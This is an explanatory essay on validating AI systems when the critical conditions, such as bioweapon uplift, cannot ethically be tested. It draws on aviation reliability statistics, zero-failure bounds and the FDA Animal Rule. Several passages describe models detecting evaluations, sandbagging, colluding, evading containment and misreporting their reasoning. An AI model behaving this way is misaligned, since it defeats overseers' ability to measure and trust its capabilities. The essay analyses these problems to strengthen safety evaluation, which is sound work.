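# Validating AI systems when the conditions that matter cannot ethically be tested

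## Why some conditions cannot be sampled, and what validation then requires

Validating a system means showing that it will do what people need in the conditions where they will rely on it. The usual method is to try the system in those conditions, or very similar ones, and count the failures. For some AI systems, it would be unethical to create the conditions that matter most. For instance, before a company releases a large language model, it has to decide whether the model would help a person with little training make a pathogen and start an epidemic. The direct test, which would be unethical to run, is to give some novices the model, give others only a search engine, and see which group causes more outbreaks.

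Developers still have to judge risks that they cannot test directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, describes how the company did this. Its threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. When asked to design DNA fragments that evade the checks of DNA synthesis companies, it met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. These results do not measure the probability of an epidemic. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full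 confidence whether a model passes this threshold", treated the model as though it did, and put safeguards around it.

Since 2025, companies have followed this pattern in practice, taking precautions without answering the epidemic question either way. Anthropic added protections when it released the earlier Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out such help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took extra precautions with new models that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

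### Four reasons the data are missing

The epidemic is an example of a target condition, the real situation in which a system must be safe or effective but which nobody can sample. Data from a target condition can be missing for four reasons, which differ in whether and how they can be overcome.

The plainest reason some conditions cannot be sampled is that collecting the data would harm people, and neither a bigger budget nor a licence changes that. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) went about as far as is ethically possible in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 people without expert knowledge to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an unreleased model and others using ordinary internet search. Specialists graded the plans, but nobody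 carried one out. The researchers call this gap between planning an attack and carrying it out irreducible, and it is hard to see how they could be wrong.

Sometimes the obstacle to testing is the law. In Britain it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, so a developer that prompts its own image generator to see whether it will produce them risks committing the offence. The news site DIGIT reported that this liability kept developers from running the test. In November 2025 ministers proposed to let "authorised testers" examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. A UK government policy paper describes regulations that would give these testers a defence to the relevant offences. The bill containing the proposal became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act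 2026* (2026), but only some provisions were in force by the end of June.

A legislature can remove this kind of legal obstacle, and testers can then observe what they were worried about. But with weapons, both the law and the potential harm limit testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons may unintentionally breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. A legal defence would let them do the study, but they still could not observe the harm itself, such as an epidemic.

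A condition may also have stopped occurring. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, but a drug against it could still matter a great deal because the virus might escape from a laboratory or someone might rebuild it. There are no patients to test the drug on, so a trial would require infecting people. US regulators addressed this problem with the Animal Rule of 2002, which accepts animal evidence of efficacy when human trials are unethical and field trials infeasible.

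Finally, a test may be lawful and safe but fail to elicit the behaviour. Testers may lack the right prompt or tools, or the model may refuse. The model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) lists this among the new difficulties for safety testing, since models can change their behaviour in response. Or the model may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Failure to elicit the behaviour is perhaps the most misleading of the four cases because the test still produces data, and the data look reassuring, whereas in the smallpox case the lack of patients is obvious.

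Conditions that are only rare or expensive to sample are a separate problem. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rates *p* that remain plausible at 95% confidence are those for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is at least 0.05. For large *n*, these are rates below about 3/*n*. Showing that an automated car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death. That is slow and expensive, but each mile without a death lowers the bound. When nobody can sample the target condition, *n* is zero, and the formula permits every rate from 0 to 1. Fatal crashes are a borderline case because nobody can ethically stage one with people inside, but waiting for crashes on public roads does produce data. The public is exposed to the system in the meantime.

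### One cause, two gaps

The standard way to find gaps in training data is to hold back some of the examples and test on those. If a driving system was trained on too few snow scenes, it does badly on the snow scenes in the test set, and its developers film more snow. This works only if the developers have examples of the condition to hold back. When a condition is missing from the training data because collecting examples would cause harm or break the law, or because the condition no longer exists, it is missing from the test data for the same reason. The system is then likely to have a fault that the test does not reveal, and the developer can still report an excellent average score.

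Invented examples only partly help. Developers can write imaginary conversations with terrorists, train a model to refuse them, and hold some out for testing. A high score then shows that the model handles the kind of attackers its developers imagined, but not necessarily real ones.

The same problem affects even the methods meant to expose hidden abilities. One proposal is to train a model further on a dangerous task so that it can no longer hide what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, grant that this may work for known software flaws, where people can supply examples. It fails for kinds of attack that no human has found: "We can't train on examples we don't have." Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a smaller version of the problem. A developer randomly splits ten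 dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and collusion between models is among the test tasks. If the model holds back only on collusion, training on the other five tasks doesn't change that behaviour. Random splitting therefore gives very little reassurance with ten examples, though it does give reassurance with thousands.

### Proxies, bridges and two kinds of validity

Because testers cannot study the target condition directly, they study a proxy, such as a harmless laboratory task, an animal, a simulation, or a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. The bridge is the argument, with its supporting measurements, that a result from the proxy also holds in the target condition. Suppose a chatbot helps novices grow low-risk bacteria. To conclude that it would also help them with a dangerous organism, testers have to show that the skills are much the same,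 that the chatbot's help is as good with the dangerous organism, and that the attempt would not fail anyway for lack of materials or equipment. The bacteria experiment establishes none of these claims, which together form the bridge.

Any proxy study raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is internal validity, or whether the result is true of the thing studied. In the Amazon experiment, that means whether the model caused the better plans. The graders did not know which plans were written with the model's help, which counts in the study's favour. But everyone who revised a plan on the second day had the model, so part of any improvement between the days could come from having had longer to think. A further control group that revised without the model would fix this.

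External validity is whether a result holds in the setting of interest. Here, that means whether a plan that earns higher marks is more likely to kill people. A control group cannot help answer this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such difficulties as unavoidable when researchers use safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A study can have excellent internal validity and little or no external validity, and most of the dispute over untestable conditions is about external validity.

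### Where a capability evaluation can break

A capability evaluation tries to establish how much harm a model could do, whatever it is inclined to do. Redwood Research describes its purpose as producing an upper bound on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, and divides the work into four steps:

1. State a risk measure.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles what a model would have to do to score dangerously on that measure.
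3. Elicit: prompt the model, equip it with tools or train it further, to bring out the most it can do on the proxy.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy result to the original measure.

The worked example is sabotage by a coding model. The measure is the number of hidden weaknesses the model plants in a company's software, and the proxy is a set of programming problems in which it tries to plant them under monitoring. A team of testers prompts the model to attack as well as it can, and statistical methods extend the result to real use. This example is relatively easy because sabotaging practice code hurts nobody and the proxy can closely resemble the target, whereas every step is harder for the epidemic.

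The risk measure for weapons is usually uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools alone, but researchers compute it differently. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the model by performance without it. Gupta and colleagues subtract one from the other, and count the difference as material only if it reaches 10% of the scale. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, the ratio would show a fifty-fold uplift, but the difference would fall short of the threshold. The two groups also disagree about statistics. Gupta and colleagues' Amazon study applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when a study makes many. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and that a missed danger does more harm here than a false alarm.

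These choices affect verdicts. The Amazon rule also required gains both in writing a plan from scratch and in revising one. Only the radiological plans passed, although specialists in all four fields judged some of the model's instruction to be of expert quality, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. A different rule might have led to a different verdict on the same plans, and more data would not show which rule is right.

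The proxy task can fail by leaving out whatever makes the real task hard, or by rewarding the wrong thing. Anthropic concedes that the automatic grader in the DNA-fragment test may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus, and it intends to drop the test. The obvious repair would be to build the fragments and see whether a virus grows, which is close to the act that the test exists to prevent. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the volunteers in human trials and their facilities may not resemble the most likely attackers and their facilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the danger.

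Elicitation fails when testers get less out of a model than someone else later will. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and working procedures, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only reflect the tester's skill. Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that evaluations give lower bounds on ability, whereas the four-step scheme needs an upper bound. The problem persists in newer systems. Anthropic ran some of its 2026 weapons tests on a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals would not distort the results, but even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. The company judged the effect too small to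 change its conclusions.

The lack of data becomes a problem when evaluators extrapolate. In the Amazon study, specialists estimated each plan's chance of delivering a weapon and of causing mass casualties, and the researchers compared the average estimates with the success rate of known historical attempts. But the estimates were guesses about plans nobody had carried out, and most of the historical attackers had no such AI model. After the radiological result, the company trained the model against that misuse and strengthened its filters, and the model exceeded no threshold in a retest. This is somewhat reassuring, but the retest used the same framework as the first test and shares any flaws in it.

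### Four views of what could justify deployment

The strictest view is that only evidence from the target condition can justify deployment, so a system that cannot be tested in that condition should not be used in it. A second view is that proxy evidence can be enough if it meets criteria set in advance, as it can for drugs under the Animal Rule. A third is that developers should bound the worst a model can do and make an inability argument, namely that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even when testers try as hard as they can to elicit its abilities. A fourth is that some uncertainty will remain after any testing, so developers should release systems in stages, with safeguards and a real power to withdraw them.

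Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is how well proxies predict, and medicine has a long record of comparing animals with people to draw on. Another is whether elicitation reaches abilities that a model hides or that testers do not know how to bring out. If it does not, an inability argument is unsupported. A third is whether a model behaves the same way under test as it does in use. If it does not, a proxy result or an uneventful first stage of release can mislead. The last is whether simulation can supply the missing training examples and tests. A good enough simulator would supply both, but someone would first have to check it against conditions that nobody has been able to observe.

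## The view that without direct evidence there is no justification

Most defenders of the strictest view claim only that nobody should deploy an untested system if its failure could kill many people. Much of their case comes from aircraft software engineers. They faced the problem around 1990, when computers were taking over flight controls and the required failure rates were far too low to measure.

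### How little a clean record establishes

The usual requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

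The hard part is showing that a program meets the requirement. Suppose it has run for *T* hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence, and calculate the chance of a further *t* hours without failure as *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the assessor would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

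Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a test that runs copies of a system until one fails. If the system is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, the expected wait for a failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

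Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find.

Engineers could either accept lower reliability requirements or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, a choice Butler and Finelli called "a terrible bind." Aviation regulators mostly chose the second. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted, as *Design for Validation* reports, that nobody could fully verify the software. Britain's nuclear regulators were more cautious. In their guidelines, they never credited safety software with a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 each time it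 had to act, so plants also needed separate protection.

At more modest reliability levels, a record without failures can be enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The 3 in the 3/*n* bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. Even a low bound can allow a lot of harm when a system is widely used, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million requests.

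Running 30,000 trials may be quite practical for a language model. Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging the outputs.

### Whether knowledge of the mechanism can replace trials

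One reply is that assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Assessors can tell from its architecture and training data that it cannot process audio, without testing it on 300 recordings.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general statistical case for using such knowledge. When an event has never occurred in the data, different ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting advice. After 300 trials without a failure, for instance, two standard ways give expected failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. The paper also concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", warning that deliberately cautious bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions.

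Littlewood and Strigini agree that prior knowledge counts, but they ask where it comes from. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers can run the system for only 1,000. An assessor who is confident after the test must have been about as confident before it, so the test adds almost nothing. A good record for the design method doesn't add much either. If ten earlier projects all met the requirement, their formula still gives the next project a one in twelve chance of missing it. Mathematical proofs can remove some kinds of error, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

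The reply therefore refutes the view that only trials count as evidence, and it is conclusive for GPT-2 and audio. It is much weaker for the abilities that worry people in large models, because a text-only design rules out hearing but not useful advice on growing a virus. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what a system will be able to do until they test it, and that sometimes even testing does not tell them.

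### Conditions outside the sample

A bound from clean trials applies only to further trials of the same kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a proxy test in which a model helps an amateur take a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. After 30,000 exam questions, evaluators could put a tight bound on how often the model helps with such questions, but they would still have no bound on how often its help works in a laboratory.

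Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) put this in mathematical form in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They show that good performance under one distribution of cases guarantees nothing about another unless something connects the two. The number of trials needed to estimate performance in *m* unrelated settings grows roughly in proportion to *m*. Related settings need fewer trials, because testers can draw from one mixed pool and give more weight to the cases typical of each setting.

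The number of trials this shortcut requires depends on how well the pool covers each setting. Suppose the target condition is a slice of the pool. If the slice makes up 1% of the pool, testers need about 100 times as many trials as they would by sampling the condition directly, and about 1,000 times as many if it makes up 0.1%. If the condition cannot ethically be included in the pool, no number of trials is enough. The theorem covers only settings in which every case that can occur also has some chance of appearing in the test.

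Wu and colleagues also consider claims that a system is correct on every input. A system's errors can all fall within a small set of inputs that nobody tries. If it fails on *M* of 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs, testers who can see only its answers need on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*M* queries to find an error. For 40-bit inputs and 1,000 errors, that is about a billion queries.

Extrapolation can also go wrong when the test looks very thorough. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But some inputs may be hard for every team. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, conclude that the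 versions were independent, and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem at failure rates high enough to observe. They had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and joint errors were much more common than independence would predict.

This argument would forbid every smallpox drug if applied without exception, because results from infected animals or from patients with related diseases are not a sample of people with smallpox. A regulator who insisted on such a sample would leave doctors with no drug to give if the virus came back. This objection is decisive against the strict view as a universal rule, but weaker against the narrower claim about catastrophic failures. A smallpox drug can be kept in a stockpile until there is an outbreak. If it then fails, most of the people it fails were already in grave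 danger, and doctors can learn from the first cases. A model that helps somebody start an epidemic harms people who never chose to use the model and who might have been safe if the developer had not released it.

### Testing for the absence of a capability

The strict view has a practical use even for people who reject it, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) turn this into a statistical test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The evaluator chooses a threshold *p*<sub>0</sub>, an unacceptable success rate on a dangerous task, and starts by assuming that the model's true rate is at least that high. The evaluator then runs *n* independent trials, counts the successes, and declares the capability absent only if a model at the threshold would rarely succeed so few times.

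With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, the evaluator needs 299 trials with no successes. Fifty trials with no successes would rule out only rates above 5.8%, and a model exactly at the threshold would pass that shorter test about 60% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little data to support the thresholds their policy claims imply.

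The power of this test is the chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model gets through 299 trials without a success only 74% of the time, so the evaluator would wrongly hold back about a quarter of such models. Running 473 trials and allowing one success keeps the same protection against dangerous models and raises the power to 92%. Evaluators can also check the evidence after each trial and stop once it is strong enough either way. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which considers the same method for automated driving, cautions that evaluators must set the method's two reference rates more strictly than the rate they would accept, because otherwise inadequate systems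 pass too often.

Reversing the burden of proof also changes which statistical corrections are cautious. Vaccaro and colleagues' warning about strict corrections applies to studies that look for evidence of danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi look for evidence that a capability is absent, so the same correction makes a model harder to clear. To keep the total risk of a wrong clearance at 5% across ten capabilities, an evaluator would need 528 clean trials for each one instead of 299. Vaccaro and colleagues want a similar reversal when a study finds no uplift, with researchers showing that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand instead of reporting "no significant difference".

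The test depends heavily on the trials being independent. If 300 prompts are rewordings of ten questions, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten clean trials cannot rule out rates up to 26%. The threshold must also account for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who can try 1,000 times and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

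*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety. If a model causes harm once in a million uses and testers can run only 10,000 trials, it passes 99% of the time. A safe model passes every time, so a pass hardly helps to distinguish the two.

### The assumptions behind a pass

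Even a large, well-designed test covers only the tasks in it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list what a developer has to assume to conclude that a model is safe because it failed a proxy task. They identify three assumptions for a model that already exists.

One assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm. Another is that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy must also fail the real task. This is demanding, because a model might do badly on an exam about pathogens and still be good at working out why an experiment went wrong. The remaining assumption is that elicitation has brought out everything relevant that the model can do.

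Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators would need to know at least as much as the attackers and have advantages over them, such as permission to train the model further while the public gets only monitored access. For a model that causes harm on its own initiative, they see no current way to justify the assumptions about proxies and elicitation. Such a model could find routes to harm that no human has considered, and evaluators would have to find the true limits of its capabilities, which is much harder than outdoing human attackers.

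Forecasting the abilities of future models requires seven assumptions. Developers usually watch for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They have to assume that they know the future routes to harm, that their proxies measure the precursors, and that they can elicit those precursors. They also assume that a model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursor, and that the gap in computing power between the two is wide enough to test a model after the precursor appears but before the dangerous ability does. Finally, they assume that they can track everything that improves models, including algorithms and data, and use this to make accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible, but they find no good evidence that the gap is wide enough and no track record to support the forecasts.

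They propose that regulators make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and that outside experts review the defence. If the defence is inadequate, development should stop. Withholding the model from release would not be enough, because thieves could steal it or it could escape its developer's control. They would still run evaluations when the assumptions are unsupported, but developers could not use the results to argue that a system is safe.

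An assumption about elicitation is unavoidable, as a simple example shows. A model could check whether each input comes from a test, pass test inputs to a component that gives harmless answers, and use everything it knows on the rest. Its test transcripts could be identical to those of a model that is always harmless, and then no statistic calculated from them could distinguish the two, whether there were 30 trials or 30,000. Language models can in fact underperform strategically on tests they detect. Adding different kinds of tests might not help much either. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, all the tests together can reveal only what that strategy allows.

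But the construction also counts against the strict view. A model could behave well during its first year of real use and then change, and until then its record would look just like a safe model's. Direct evidence is therefore open to the same kind of doubt, because relying on it also means assuming that the future will resemble the past in the relevant ways. Direct evidence usually needs fewer and weaker assumptions than proxy evidence, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the strict view requires a difference in kind rather than degree.

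### Who withholds, and what it costs

OpenAI came close to acting on the strict view in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By early September, it had concluded that Astra did reach its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, but it still planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, held in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

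*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

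These fears only partly support the strict view. Mills' sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Such behavior is positive evidence of danger, so people who accept proxy evidence could also withhold a model because of it.

Withholding a model from the public may also leave much of the risk in place. Anthropic had no plans to release its "Model 2", which it called one of many exploratory models, but its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work. The company told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Someone who thinks a model should not be released while a condition remains untested therefore has to explain why it can still be used internally. Barnett and Thiergart's call to halt development is at least consistent on this point.

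Withholding a system can also do harm, and Littlewood and Strigini took that harm seriously. Human surgeons make mistakes, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating where a surgeon cannot. Computerised flight controls can protect an aircraft from some pilot errors. In such cases the existing risk is known, and demanding near-perfect software could lead to deaths. Looking back in 2011, they wrote that systems that could not be shown to meet their requirements could be deployed with limited confidence or not at all. Another option was to set looser requirements, at least at first, and to treat the choice openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

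This reply is strong when the alternative is measurably bad and the possible harm is limited. It is weaker for a model that might contribute to an epidemic, where the benefits would have to outweigh an enormous harm of unknown probability. Some of the benefits may not require public release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can use the theorem without access to the model.

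According to Marks, companies keep building AI partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If a rival will soon release a similar model with weaker safeguards, a company that withholds its own model does little to protect the public and still deprives people of the benefits. This weakens the case for a single company to withhold its model, but it is not an objection to a rule that binds all companies, which Barnett and Thiergart ask regulators for.

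## The view that proxy evidence can suffice if fixed conditions are met

The Animal Rule of 2002 is the most developed legal form of the view that proxy evidence can be enough. Under the rule, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts animal evidence only if it meets four criteria fixed in advance.

### How the rule arose

The rule grew out of a dispute over pyridostigmine bromide, a drug for a muscle disease. In the 1980s the US Army was studying it as protection against the nerve agent soman. The animal results were promising, but FDA told the Army in 1988 that it had no way to approve a drug for this use based on animal studies, as Aebersold (2011) recounts in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*. Before the Gulf War, FDA instead waived the requirement for informed consent, and soldiers took the drug under orders as an experimental treatment. Many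 veterans later fell ill, and veterans' groups blamed the experimental products.

In 1996 the Army applied for approval by a different route, which accepts a laboratory marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The Army used the drug's effect on an enzyme in the blood as its marker. Paul Leber, who directed the FDA division for such drugs, took a position close to the strict view. He objected that no reasonable person could predict a benefit until someone had shown in humans that the marker predicts one. Robert Temple, another FDA director, thought that animal and human data together could sometimes be enough, but agreed that the Army had not made its case for this marker. Leber replied that he had never ruled out animal data altogether and had only called the inference imprudent.

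In July 1997 the FDA asked the public what evidence other than human trials could show that such products work, and whether testers could ever ethically expose volunteers to toxic substances. One of the nine comments on exposing volunteers proposed that developers who trusted their antidotes should try them on themselves. The Defense Department strongly opposed exposing anyone and said that sublethal doses would be uninformative. The litigation group of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, said that approval based on animal data would be illegal but did not explain why.

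Public Citizen had at least one reason for distrust. Its *Chronology of Pyridostigmine Bromide (PB) Cover-up* describes an Army animal study, presented in 1990, in which the drug reduced protection against VX, another nerve agent. Public Citizen says the Defense Department did not mention this when it asked FDA for the waiver. The finding shows how narrow an animal result can be, though it has no bearing on whether animal evidence is legal.

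FDA proposed the rule in 1999 and issued it on 31 May 2002, months after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States. The Army reapplied for approval of pyridostigmine in January 2003, and FDA approved it the next month for use against soman only.

### When a company may use it

The FDA's Animal Rule covers only products against serious or life-threatening conditions caused by toxic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. Even when human trials are unethical and field trials infeasible, a company may use the rule only if no other route to approval is open, according to the FDA's *Animal Rule Information*. *Vaccine Licensure in the Absence of Human Efficacy Data* (Finch, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes using the rule as a necessity rather than a choice. Without that restriction, companies could use the weaker standard for drugs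 they could test on patients but would rather not. An equivalent restriction for AI would stop developers from relying on a proxy when they could lawfully and safely run the real test.

### The four criteria and the errors they guard against

The company must show that it is reasonably well understood how the substance does harm and how the product prevents it. This guards against effects peculiar to the animal. Soman, for example, permanently disables an enzyme that muscles need to work properly. Pyridostigmine temporarily binds to some of the enzyme, which keeps soman off it.

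In tests, the drug protected monkeys and guinea pigs well but did much less for rabbits and some rodents. The animals that benefited little have high levels of a different enzyme that binds soman, so they already had some protection. Given the human levels of that enzyme, Temple concluded that people would probably respond like monkeys. Without knowing this mechanism, FDA would have had no principled way to choose between the conflicting animal results, and the application could have failed.

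The effect must also appear in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, unless a single species is a well-characterised model. This reduces the risk of relying on a result peculiar to one species. An animal can catch a disease and still be a bad model of it, so testing several species is not enough on its own. An FDA *Concept Paper* gives the example of mice and guinea pigs, which are susceptible to anthrax, though the disease works differently in them than in people.

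FDA nevertheless accepted guinea pigs in 2023 for Cyfendus, a newer anthrax vaccine whose added immune stimulant works poorly in rabbits. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Khurana, 2023) reports that a study of the untreated disease had found its course comparable in guinea pigs, rabbits and monkeys. The new evidence may well justify the change, although it arrived when the usual species had become inconvenient. FDA has also used the single-species exception, approving Cyanokit, a cyanide antidote, mainly on one placebo-controlled study in dogs.

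Researchers must measure an outcome in the animals that is clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness. Otherwise a company could win approval for a drug that improves a blood test result but saves no lives. The Army's enzyme marker had faced this objection in the 1990s.

Finally, data from animals and people must allow the company to choose an effective human dose, because a drug may protect animals only at concentrations that people never reach. For most drugs, companies compare concentrations in the blood, but for vaccines they compare immune responses, as Finch, Dowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bridging Animal and Human Data in Pursuit of Vaccine Licensure*.

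All of this concerns efficacy, and the company must still show in people that the product is safe. It usually can, because volunteers can take an antidote without taking the poison. Human safety data matter a great deal because governments may give these products to large numbers of healthy people. In 2008 a committee appointed by Congress reported that about a quarter of the 697,000 US veterans of the Gulf War were ill, and it implicated pyridostigmine and pesticides. Two years later a National Academy of Sciences committee found the human evidence insufficient to establish any specific cause. Pyridostigmine's safety for soldiers was hard to settle even though doctors had been prescribing the drug since 1955.

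FDA also attaches conditions to an approval. The company must study the product's benefit in people if that becomes feasible and ethical, FDA may restrict how doctors use it, and recipients must be told, beforehand if possible, that the evidence of efficacy came only from animals.

### The anthrax vaccine, step by step

FDA first licensed the anthrax vaccine BioThrax in 1970. In 2015 FDA also approved it for people who may already have inhaled anthrax spores, making it the first vaccine approved under the Animal Rule. These people take antibiotics for 60 days, but some spores may outlast the treatment, so the vaccine has to produce immunity by the time the antibiotics stop.

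Some human evidence already supported vaccination before exposure. In the 1950s, researchers tested an earlier anthrax vaccine on workers at four mills that processed animal hides. They estimated its efficacy at 92.5%, with a lower confidence limit of 65%. But 21 of the 26 cases were skin infections, and the trial did not test vaccination after exposure. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for BioThrax cites only animal evidence of efficacy for that use.

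Researchers gave rabbits two injections, four weeks apart, of either a placebo or vaccine diluted 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. On day 70 they exposed the rabbits to airborne spores at about 200 times the dose that kills half of unprotected animals. A similar study in monkeys included a group that received undiluted vaccine. Beasley, Brasel and Comer (2016), in *First vaccine approval under the FDA Animal Rule*, report that the strongest dose in each study protected every animal and that weaker doses protected fewer. The weaker doses were necessary because researchers could not have worked out how much immunity is enough if every vaccinated animal had lived.

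**Linking antibodies to survival.** Shortly before exposure, the researchers measured how well each animal's antibodies neutralised anthrax toxin. They then fitted a logistic curve, which relates the antibody level *x* to the probability of survival:

P(survival) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* + *b* log *x*)</sup>)

The values of *a* and *b* are estimated from which animals survived. Survival is 70% where *a* + *b* log *x* equals the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. This corresponded to an antibody level of 0.56 in rabbits and 0.29 in monkeys. FDA regarded 70% as a reasonable survival benefit and used the more demanding rabbit figure for the main test in people.

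Two hundred healthy adults received three doses over four weeks. On day 63, just after a course of antibiotics would have ended, researchers measured their antibodies with the same kind of test. Of the 184 people in the analysis, 131 (71.2%) reached the rabbit level, with a 95% confidence interval from 64.1% to 77.6%. The trial passed because success required the lower end of the interval to be at least 40%. The monkey level was easier to reach, and 172 people (93.5%) reached it.

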